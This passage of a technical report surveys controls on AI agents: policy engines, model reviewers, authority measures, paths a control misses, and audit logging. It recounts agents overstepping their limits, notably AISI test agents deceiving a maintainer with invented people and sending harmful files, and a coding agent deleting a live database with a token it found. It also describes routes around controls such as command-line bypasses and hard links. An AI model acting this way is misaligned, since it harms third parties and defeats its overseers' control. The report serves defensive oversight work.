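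When Tether was tested against an agent that was trying to get round it, early versions let 40% of the attacks succeed, partly because they failed to track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero. Tether also has mathematical proofs that its policy keeps secret data from leaving, but the proofs apply to the 11 kinds of action and don't help if Tether misses a copy.

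None of these results covers the three payments of $4,000. AgentCap's policy language has no field for an amount of money, so its single-use tokens would not limit the total spent. Tether leaves counts and rate limits to future work. The evidence for checks that use an agent's history is therefore much stronger for hidden instructions and leaked data than for cumulative spending, even though a spending total is simpler to define.

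### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write the policy that each of these systems enforces. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, so that a compliance officer could choose "require approval before this type of action" and fill in the action and the agents concerned without programming. They recommend first running a new rule in a mode that logs its decisions but blocks nothing, to find out which legitimate work it would stop. A trial of the daily limit might reveal a vendor that regularly sends four large invoices on the last day of the month.

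Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the descriptions of the tools and the tasks, and left them unchanged during the tests. Even people who know a system well make mistakes when they combine rules. In a customer-service policy, AgentCap's analysis tool found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule prohibited the agent from holding at the same time. A company can run this kind of analysis before a policy takes effect.

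In ActGov, a language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of earlier failures. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, then looks for a combination of facts in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules, and if none exists, an administrator reviews them. The solver can prove that the rules never allow, for example, an outgoing message prompted by untrusted text, but it cannot discover a requirement that nobody stated, such as "do not renew contracts".

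Most errors in these tests blocked legitimate work. An agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks under ActGov's rules, which GPT-5.5 had revised over ten rounds with human review. Zhang and colleagues then removed the human review, cut the revisions to five rounds and used half the training examples. The agent completed between 28% and 53% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules, and at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. These runs changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of human review.

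Rules written for one kind of work also transferred badly. When the same agent used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, it completed 10% of the ordinary tasks instead of 60%. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, completion fell from 76% to 22%. No attack succeeded in either test, but few companies would keep an agent that completed only 10% of its tasks. A company that adds tools or takes on new kinds of tasks will probably need to revise its rules each time.

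Writing new rules for each task avoids some of this but causes other mistakes. Progent, an earlier system, has a model generate a policy while the agent runs. In AgentCap's tests with GPT-4o, agents completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 78% with AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated, so they rejected other correct values.

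Wrong denials can also build up. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after every denial. With the default settings, three denials in a row take the score from 0.8 to about 0.27, which is low enough for AgentCap to revoke all the agent's tokens and isolate it. AgentCap would treat an honest agent repeatedly denied by a faulty rule the same way as an attacker.

A rule that permits too much is harder to notice than one that blocks too much, because nobody complains when work goes through. A benchmark will reveal the problem only if it includes an attack that exploits the gap. Teams that use a model to write rules should therefore check what the rules allow at least as carefully as what they block.

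Sistla and colleagues also used a model to draft and revise Tether's 24 rules. They compare this task with developing practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, which took roughly five years. They refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks until the policy stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the low rates of blocked runs in the table may not carry over to a company with different software.

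### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A company can avoid writing detailed rules by asking a second language model to review each action. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a reviewer of this kind in the coding tool Claude Code, on the runs that Tether could interpret. They tested it with its default instructions and again with Tether's rules and labels added:

| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Harmless runs blocked |
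|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Giving the model the written policy reduced its false alarms but did not make it apply the policy consistently. It sometimes allowed requests to servers outside the approved list, which a fixed rule would not do. It also gave different verdicts on the same run at different times, and neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

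The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out runs that require judging content, where a model would have the advantage. The gap also comes mostly from one benchmark. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the added rules caught 143 of 145 attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0% of harmless runs. A company whose work resembles LinuxArena's tasks might reasonably prefer the model.

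Fixed rules are the better choice for anything a company can state exactly, such as a payment limit, an approved list or a ban on uploading certain files. They give the same answer each time, an auditor can reproduce a decision from the record, and persuasive text in an email doesn't affect them. A model is more useful for judging what a document means. A company can also use both. Kaptein and colleagues treat a model's review as one more step in the path, so a fixed rule can require that review before a payment and still enforce the $10,000 limit regardless of the review's result.

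ActGov's division of work between a model and a fixed rule suits the subscription renewal. The model would read the vendor's notice and classify the payment as settling an existing bill or creating a new commitment. The rule would escalate every new commitment. It would be easy to audit, but if the model misclassified the payment, the rule would give the wrong result.

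## When permitted actions produce unauthorised outcomes

A rule that correctly refuses a payment achieves little if the agent can make the same payment another way. Policy checks work only on the requests that reach them, and an agent with a command line, a browser or a helper agent often has several routes to the same result. To measure this problem, one group of researchers recently counted the results that agents could bring about under different permission settings, and another recorded which of an agent's actions a control checked.

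### How many principals a result requires

Separation of duty is an old security principle under which a sensitive task needs more than one person. *AuthorityLens* turns it into a measure for agents and illustrates it with three banks that each owe a client compensation. In the first bank, the case handler has no access to payments, so she cannot compensate the client. In the second, she can pay the client directly. In the third, she can only request the payment, and a payment reviewer has to approve it. The second and third banks can both compensate the client, but the second needs one principal to do so and the third needs two.

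The researchers call such a group a minimal sufficient coalition. Its members can bring about the outcome together, and the group fails if any one of them drops out. An outcome can have several coalitions because there may be several routes to it. If *m(x)* is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, two measures describe a configuration:

- system authority: `v = reachable outcomes / all outcomes on the list`
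- authority separation: `m̄ = average of m(x) over the reachable outcomes`

For the single outcome of compensating the client, the first bank has *v* = 0 and no value for *m̄*. The second has *v* = 1 and *m̄* = 1, and the third has *v* = 1 and *m̄* = 2. A new permission setting can therefore change how much a system can do, how many principals must act together, or both.

The list for agents contains 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials, grouped into 46 categories. Files and their content account for 146 outcomes, software development and delivery for 99, and applications and business records for 62. Each outcome has a contract that defines the starting conditions and what counts as completion. For instance, replacing a credential counts as complete only if the new one works and the old one has stopped working.

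### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

The researchers examined OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, three coding agents that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They read the source code of specific versions to find the available routes, then carried out the operations in controlled environments with made-up data and credentials. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves.

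| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | One principal | Two principals | Three principals | *m̄* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
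| Gemini, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with Model Review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 |

Codex's "Full Access" mode adds only two outcomes, a password change and a group activation. Its larger effect is to remove the need for a second principal, which raises the share of outcomes that the assistant can reach alone from 53% to 100%. In "Ask for approval", the second principal is the user, and 279 outcomes need both the user and the assistant. In "Approve for me", it is a reviewing model called Guardian.

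OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the ordinary way, but it can reach the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and each outcome needs only one principal. The agent can still use the command line to run other programs that change files, and it can pass work to helper agents with the same access. Someone who relies on the label might therefore choose Plan mode for an agent that should look at a project without changing it, even though the mode doesn't prevent changes.

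Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Two products therefore use the same word for modes that differ greatly in what they prevent. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that a setting's name is a poor guide to its effect.

Gemini's other modes all reach 552 outcomes but differ in how often they involve the user. Default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, and Yolo for only seven. Model Review adds a reviewing model called Conseca, which raises the number of principals by one for every outcome except the 11 that finish before the review takes place. The review makes no outcome unreachable.

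These results follow because a control must close every route to an outcome to make it unreachable. To require a second principal, the control must close or add a reviewer to every route that one principal can complete alone. For example, if a company removes the `pay_invoice` tool from its invoice agent but leaves the agent a browser that is logged in to the bank, the agent can still make the payment.

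### Checking a command and protecting a file

A control can examine a request, or it can limit what any program started by the agent can access. Codex's approval modes do both. A command policy rejects certain deletion commands or refers them to a reviewer, and a sandbox limits which files the agent's programs can change.

The researchers found that the agent could delete files by routes that the command policy did not examine. Inside the project folder, where the sandbox allows changes, the agent could delete files this way without a reviewer. Outside the folder, the sandbox blocked the deletion, so the agent still needed a reviewer. OpenCode has a similar check on files outside the project but no sandbox around its command line, so its agent could delete a file outside the project without a reviewer. A gap in a command check therefore matters much less if a boundary around the files remains.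 The researchers reported these findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September and do not claim that either has confirmed them.

The command line gives an agent a lot of authority through a single tool. An inventory might list only a handful of tools for a coding agent, but with the command line alone the agent can reach databases, network services and the systems that publish software, so counting tools gives little idea of what it can do.

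### Helper agents and reviewing agents

Adding an agent to a system can strengthen control or weaken it. The study distinguishes the two cases by scoring each principal *p*:

`a(p) = (1/n) Σ 1/d(p, x)`

Here *n* is the number of outcomes on the list, and *d(p, x)* is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x* that includes *p*. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can reach alone, ½ for one that needs a partner, and 0 for one it cannot contribute to. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the assistant scores (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764, and the user scores 0.233.

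When Codex's assistant starts a helper agent, the helper scores 0.764, the same as the assistant, whose own score doesn't change. The system now has two principals that can do the same things separately, which the study calls replication. In OpenCode, Explore, a helper meant for looking through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator scores at most 0.115 because it can only read.

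A required reviewer has the opposite effect. Gemini's assistant scores 0.916 in Yolo mode and 0.468 with Model Review on, while the reviewer scores 0.450. Adding a "checking agent" gives a company a second check only if the system refuses to proceed without that agent's agreement. Otherwise, the company has added another agent that could do the damage. A reviewer can also have authority of its own. Codex's Guardian can produce 134 of the outcomes without the assistant, although 104 of those only involve reading.

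### Capability, frequency and the quality of review

The study counts 599 possible outcomes but does not estimate how often an agent would bring one about or how much harm would follow. Every outcome has the same weight, so a minor file read counts as much as a deployment to production. The two extra outcomes in Full Access could be trivial or disastrous for a particular company without changing the total.

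The approval figures are also best cases. The researchers count a reviewer as a principal even if she clicks "yes" every time without reading the request, and they cite a report by Anthropic that people accept most permission prompts. They may also have missed routes, in which case a configuration could reach more outcomes than the table lists, or reach them with fewer principals. The results apply to particular versions of products that change often.

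A capability measure is useful before the task starts, because the "one principal" column counts the outcomes the assistant could complete without anyone else's decision. OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" is the worst of those outcomes, once the company has decided how bad each one would be. The measure can't show whether an outcome is within the task scope.

### Which actions reach a control

The number of routes also matters to a company that wants to know how much its gateway covers. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes from an agent's decision to its effect. An agent can call a tool server over the web or on the same computer, start another program, or open a network connection directly. It can also leave a program running after a call ends, or hand a job to a scheduler to run later.

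They then worked out which of these paths each of eight designs would check. The last design puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and networks.

| Design | Paths checked | Paths that depend on the set-up | What the check can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | 3 | Content of each tool call |
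| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 prevented | 4 | Content of each tool call |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3, and 1 prevented | 4 | Content of each tool call |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 1 | Tool, arguments and session |
| The harness's checks and a gateway | 5 | 1 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 1 | Argument values |
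| Kernel-level control | 13 | 1 | Files, network addresses and processes |

For example, whether a control checks a sub-agent's work depends on whether the sub-agent inherits the same configuration. One row looks doubtful because a gateway combined with the harness's checks has fewer conditional paths than the gateway alone, although the combination should cover at least as much. The main pattern does not depend on that row. Five of the 15 paths avoid every design outside the kernel, so a company cannot cover them by adding a gateway to the harness's checks.

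The kernel-level control has the widest potential coverage but receives the least information about each action. It can detect that a process opened a file or contacted an address, but not which tool or task was responsible. If the invoice agent pays the stationery supplier and then renews the document-signing subscription, the control may detect only two connections to the same payment system, whereas a gateway would at least receive the vendor and the amount.

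### Seven actions out of fifteen

Toyoda and colleagues tested the designs with a fixed set of 15 actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. They replayed the actions without a language model, so every run was the same, and used a separate sensor in the kernel to record what happened.

The harness's checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls in the set. The other eight actions, including writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. The test of the kernel-level design used a product called ActPlane, which also checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one. The eight it missed included all seven tool calls.

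A control in the kernel could therefore check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane, a real product, checked only seven of the 15 actions there. It examines only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to. Toyoda and colleagues say their runs confirmed the expected coverage, which overstates this result. The two designs had only one missed action in common, a network action, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. That is a good reason to combine them, although the researchers tested them separately.

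The study did not measure whether any control makes good decisions. A gateway that examines the subscription renewal and allows it has checked the action, even if the renewal should have been blocked. The coverage of the remaining 11 paths also rests on analysis alone. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and another team might divide the paths differently.

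The number of paths also doesn't indicate how much of a particular agent's work goes unchecked. An invoice agent with three web-based tools and no command line may use only one path, which a gateway could cover completely. For such an agent, leaving out the command line probably takes less work than monitoring everything a command line can do. A coding agent can't do much of its work without a command line, so it needs controls in more than one place.

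### Controls close to the effect

OpenAI advises companies to "place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit." The payment system should enforce payment thresholds, the code repository should block unsafe changes, and network controls should keep sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations.

Placing controls "close to the effect" makes sense because a limit in the payment system applies whether the agent starts a payment with a tool call, a browser or a script. That limit doesn't cover a different system with the same effect, such as a second bank account, so the controls have to cover every system that can produce the effect.

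However, a payment system usually has little information about the task, so OpenAI gives each layer a different job. A check between the agent and its tools compares the proposed action with the task scope, and the affected system enforces hard limits. Controls on the execution environment restrict which programs can run and where they can connect. OpenAI also wants companies to treat a reviewing model's output as advice, and never to rely on it alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

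Reviewing tools one at a time can miss problems that arise when they are combined, as with reading and emailing in the customer export. OpenAI recommends testing combinations before deployment and again after updates, because a connector that only reads data today may later be able to change it.

### AISI's test agents on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

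AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model providers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of the sandbox. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent harmful files to real people. Agents also cooperated when one left public instructions that later agents found and used.

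AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The affected project's maintainer prevented the worst outcome by refusing the code; AISI's own controls did not prevent it. AISI acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on somebody being alert.

A tighter network rule could have blocked this behaviour much earlier. The agents needed to download tools, but they did not need to post messages or propose changes to other people's software. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of test. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag it until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour.

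In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, an opinion article for VentureBeat, Bhushan (2026) calls it an authority failure when an agent uses capabilities it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, by contrast, the agent defeats the controls around it. His example of a containment failure is OpenAI's evaluations in which models got past their isolation and accessed other organisations' systems. The distinction is useful because a stronger sandbox addresses only containment failures.

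Bhushan designs identity systems, and much of his remedy is to prove who delegated each action. That proof would have added little here on its own, because AISI had started every run and granted the internet access itself, so the chain of authority was valid. The agents lacked a statement of what the access was for. AISI had not specifically told them to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope, although agents misbehaved in other runs with correct instructions.

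The incident is evidence that agents can behave like this, but the rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, is a poor estimate of how often they do. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual, and AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### A production database deleted in one call

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

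Railway, which hosted the database, has published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab says the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. The token was valid and gave access to everything in the customer's account, so Railway's system carried out the request. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

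A narrower token could have prevented this. Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The case therefore partly supports the view that well-configured access control is enough. It also shows a limit of gateways, because the agent contacted Railway directly and a gateway that handled only the company's tool calls would not have received the request.

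Railway's own deletion service was the most reliable place to stop the loss. When a person deleted a database through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours so the customer could undo the deletion, but the same request through the API took effect immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how another customer had already run into this difference with a deletion on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the recovery period applied only to the website.

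Railway recovered PocketOS's data and now delays deletions through both interfaces by 48 hours. It also delays the deletion of backups, which had appeared to be lost as well. The delay works whether a person, a script or an agent makes the request, and Railway does not need to know anything about the task. This gives somebody a chance to discover a mistake, but the data is still deleted if nobody does so within the 48 hours.

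Crane also reports that the agent, when asked, listed the safety rules it had broken. If those rules were in its instructions, they did not prevent the call, though the agent's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it acted. Railway now recommends its own MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which is too strong because an agent can still combine permitted tools badly. The safer interface also helps only if the agent cannot get a token for the less safe one.

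### An alleged deletion of live files

The evidence for a third case is much weaker. TechRadar's *I broke something* recounts a since-deleted Reddit post in which a developer said that Claude Code had destroyed more than 48,000 of his files. He had asked the agent to repair copies of his software and leave the originals alone. One job included clearing out an old test copy, in which some folders were links to the live files. The clean-up followed the links and removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be removed.

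If the account is accurate, the agent was doing what the developer had asked but failed to account for the deletion's effect on the live files. A check on the folder's name would have allowed the deletion, because the folder belonged to the test copy. Read-only access to the live files would have stopped the deletion while still letting the agent copy them. TechRadar reports that other users mainly criticised the developer for having no copy on another system. Such a copy would have let him restore the files. The clean-up also damaged the version history on his computer, leaving the list of file names but not the stored contents.

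## Recording what agents did and what changed

After an incident, investigators need to find out what the agent did and what changed as a result, but the records are usually spread over several systems. For example, the harness records an agent's request to pay a stationery supplier, while the payment system records the ledger entry for £1,840. If the two records share no identifier, an investigator has to match them by time and amount. That works for a single payment but becomes guesswork when three agents have paid the same supplier in one morning.

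### Traces, spans and identifiers

Telemetry is the data that software sends out about its own operation. A span is a timed record of one operation, with a name, a start, an end and some descriptive fields. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one piece of work. Each span carries the trace's identifier and the identifier of the span that started it, so a program can rebuild the order of events. A trace of the stationery payment might look like this:

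```
trace 9f3c
  invoke_agent invoice-agent      8.2 s
    chat                          3.1 s   model requests pay_invoice
    execute_tool pay_invoice      1.4 s
      policy decision             0.05 s  allow
      create payment              1.1 s   payment P-5530
    chat                          2.6 s   model writes closing message
```

The payment system's span joins the trace only if the gateway passes the trace identifier on with the request. Otherwise the company needs another correlation identifier, a value that several systems record so that somebody can match their entries later. For example, the payment number, P-5530, can link the gateway's log to the ledger. The task number, 4417, can link all the traces from Helen's task, which lasts all day and may produce dozens of them.

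The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the model and the conversation. None of them identifies the person who authorised the task or the policy that allowed a call, so a company should expect to add fields for both.

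The conventions are unfinished. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June so that they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's website, reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still listed them as "Development". Software that already uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless its user opts in to the new ones. Two products that both follow OpenTelemetry can therefore use different names for the same thing.

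A change to the general specification may make task numbers easier to record. Datadog describes a new kind of field that a developer sets once for a context, and every span, log entry and measurement from that context then carries it. A developer could use it to include the number 4417 throughout the agent's telemetry without changing each operation. In June, OpenTelemetry's programming libraries had not yet adopted the feature.

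### One record for one payment

For an audit, the company needs more than the timings in a trace. OpenAI's minimum list includes the person or system that started the work, the agent, the task, the relevant policy, the action and its destination, any approvals, and both the result and the "material effect". A joined record for the stationery invoice might contain these entries:

| Part | Entry | Where it comes from |
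|---|---|---|
| Person | Helen | Task token |
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2 | Workload credential and registry |
| Task | 4417: pay approved invoices received this week | Authorisation server |
| Policy decision | Allow, under version 12 of the payment rule | Policy decision point |
| Tool call | `pay_invoice`, invoice 2207, £1,840 | Gateway |
| Tool's reply | "Success", payment P-5530 | Gateway |
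| Ledger entry | P-5530: £1,840 to the stationery supplier; invoice 2207 now "paid" | Payment system |

The last two rows look redundant, but they come from different places, and the company should collect them separately.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, includes a sample log entry for one tool call. The entry links the session, the agent's plan, the call and the token that authorised it. An investigator could then search for calls that used a particular token after the agent changed its plan. In the subscription renewal, that search might find a payment made just after the agent had read the expiry date. The entry also records the policy's version and a hash of the information behind the decision. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data changes. The auditor can use it to check that the stored vendor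 status and amount are the ones the decision point received.

When several agents work together, someone must be responsible for keeping the entries linked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this responsibility to the operator of the software that coordinates the agents.

### What each system can establish

A company can collect evidence about the same payment in four places:

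| Place | Can establish | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | What the model received and wrote, and which tool it requested | What programs started by the agent did on their own |
| Gateway | Which identity requested which action, and the policy decision | Actions by other routes, and what happened after the gateway forwarded the call |
| Endpoint (the computer running the agent) | Which programs ran, and which files and network addresses they used | The business purpose of a connection |
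| Affected system | What changed, when, and under which credential | The task and the reason, unless the request carried them |

OpenAI recommends combining gateway, endpoint and harness telemetry, because the gateway's log shows the authority for an action and the harness can help explain its purpose. The coverage gaps described earlier also leave gaps in the records, because a gateway cannot log a call that never passes through it.

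Comparing the gateway log with the ledger can reveal a gap that neither shows by itself. If the ledger contains a payment under the invoice agent's credential but the gateway log has no matching call, the agent probably reached the payment system another way. If the gateway forwarded a call but the ledger has no entry, the payment may have failed or still be waiting.

### A success message, a ledger entry and an explanation

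When `pay_invoice` returns "success", the message comes from the tool, which may be a small wrapper around the payment system. It might mean only that the payment system accepted the request, which the bank could still reject later. A faulty tool could return "success" after an error, and a compromised one could return it without making any payment. The harness, the gateway and the trace may all store the message, but these copies don't independently confirm the payment because they all come from the same reply.

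The ledger entry is stronger evidence because the payment system creates it as part of making the payment. The company should read the entry directly, preferably with a separate read-only credential, and compare its amount, recipient and status with the request. Asking the tool that made the payment whether it went through would add little evidence.

Even the ledger is authoritative only for what it contains, and it does not contain the renewed contract. The payment system's record is also weak evidence if the agent can edit it, for example through administrator access to the ledger.

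The model's closing message, "I have paid invoice 2207", is weaker evidence than the tool's reply. At best it repeats that reply, and the model can write it without having made the call. The model's explanation of why it acted is weaker still, because no system keeps an independent record of its reasons to check the explanation against. The model generates the explanation from the text in its context, which may include an attacker's instructions or a leading question. PocketOS's agent, for example, could have written the same list of broken rules whatever had led to the deletion.

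*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* nevertheless asks developers to log reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Logged reasoning is useful as a source of leads. If the invoice agent writes that it is renewing the subscription because of an email, an investigator can check the harness's log for that email. Finding it there establishes that the agent received the email before the payment, but not that the email caused the payment.

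### From a record to a response

A record becomes a control when software reads it and can act on it. The mildest response is to alert a person. The gateway could also pause task 4417 by holding its remaining calls, or the control plane could reduce the agent's authority, for example by requiring approval for every payment instead of only those above £5,000.

Some triggers are exact rules, such as one that fires when a payment has no matching invoice. Others compare the agent's behaviour with its normal behaviour. Surapani and colleagues suggest looking for unusual argument values, resources, delegation chains or sequences of tool calls. This would flag an invoice agent that opens a subscription page for the first time and then makes a payment, but it would also flag one that is correctly dealing with a new supplier.

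OpenAI would limit automatic responses to clearly bounded containment measures that the company has approved in advance. Pausing one task would qualify, but people should decide ambiguous or serious cases, such as whether to cancel a supplier's contract because a monitor flagged the renewal as suspicious.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

A company usually grants an agent authority because of some evidence, such as a successful trial, and then leaves the authority in place when the circumstances change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever its supporting evidence no longer fits. The proposal separates two conditions:

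`usable evidence = { e : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X) }`

Here *e* is a piece of evidence, *t* is the current time and *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report is valid if it is genuine and has not expired, and applicable if its assumptions hold now. Usable evidence supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision", and the company's policy turns those claims into limits. These limits can never exceed the ceiling that the agent's principal has set.

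The example is a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. Its ceiling is $30,000 an order, but the policy allows it only $10,000 on the available evidence. The market then enters conditions that the earlier evaluation did not cover:

| | Familiar market | Unfamiliar market | Familiar market again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation still valid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation applicable? | Yes | No | Yes |
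| What the agent may do | Place live orders itself | Propose simulated orders for human approval | Restored |
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 | Restored |
| Authority version | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent's model, tools and credentials stay the same throughout, so ordinary access control would not change its permissions, even though there is no longer evidence for trusting it with live orders.

The version number lets the gateway reject an order if the agent's authority changes after approval. Before the order leaves, the gateway compares the version it was approved under with the current one. If they differ, the gateway rejects the order and the agent has to ask again under the new limits. In the test, the order approved under the old version never reached the simulated broker. Shajari did not test a change that arrives after this last check but before a real broker accepts the order.

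The limits depend on the policy as well as the evidence. In another test, two policies were applied to the same facts about the unfamiliar market. The cautious policy restricted the agent to $1,000 proposals, while the more tolerant one let it keep placing live orders of up to $5,000. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which no evidence depended on, did not change the agent's authority.

Comparing version numbers took an average of 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating authority after a relevant change took 3.6 microseconds. These timings exclude time spent on networks, databases and permanent logging, and they come from a security-operations version of the software, not the trading version.

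The same approach would suit the invoice agent. Suppose the company tested the agent on 500 past invoices and the supplier then replaced the agent's model. The test report would still be genuine, but it would describe the earlier system. The agent could go back to preparing payments for Helen's approval until somebody repeated the test. Shajari ran a similar case, in which replacing the trading agent's model reduced the agent's authority.

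The experiments are good evidence that the prototype applies its rules consistently. They are much weaker evidence that a company could rely on it, because the market change was a controlled input and the software did not have to recognise an unfamiliar market itself. The design also allows an agent's recorded behaviour, such as repeated contradictory decisions, to reduce its authority. Shajari did not test this feature, which comes closest to using audit records as a control. Shajari sensibly advises against treating one odd action as proof of failure, since an agent may have a good reason to reverse a decision.

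### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Reducing authority may not be enough once an agent has caused harm. OpenAI treats stopping the agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because each leaves something running:

| Response | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The model makes no further tool calls | Another service can use a token it has already received |
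| Revoke its credentials | Systems that check for revocation refuse new requests | The agent keeps working with data it has read and any other credentials it finds |
| Both | The agent's work and its known access | Payments the bank has already accepted, and jobs running under other credentials |

Suppose Helen notices the renewal and closes the agent's process. If the agent had already scheduled a second payment, the scheduler could still make it because the token would still be valid. If she revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent may look for another way to pay when its payment is refused. This risk is real, since PocketOS's agent found its token on the user's machine.

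The company therefore needs to do both and then check the affected systems for anything still in progress. This check is faster if the record separates attempts that a control blocked from actions that took effect. Helen needs to review a policy if the gateway refused the renewal, but if it appears in both the ledger and the supplier's records, she has to cancel the contract. OpenAI recommends practising the response, including to an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving agents broad autonomy.

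### Missing and late records

A monitor can respond only to records that arrive. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Each component can send a regular signal even when it has nothing to report, so that a missing signal triggers an alert. A company could also require approval for every payment call while the ledger's records are missing.

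Busy systems often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough for finding slow operations, but it may omit the trace that contains the renewal. Audit records for payments and disclosures should therefore go to a separate store that keeps all of them.

Delay can matter as much as loss. In the AISI incident, nearly all of the three-day delay came before anyone noticed the misconduct. Faster detection would not have saved PocketOS's database, though, because it disappeared in nine seconds. An alert can limit a series of bad payments, but it comes too late to stop a single irreversible action.

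### Tampering

An attacker who controls an agent may try to edit its log. A common defence is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

`hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)`

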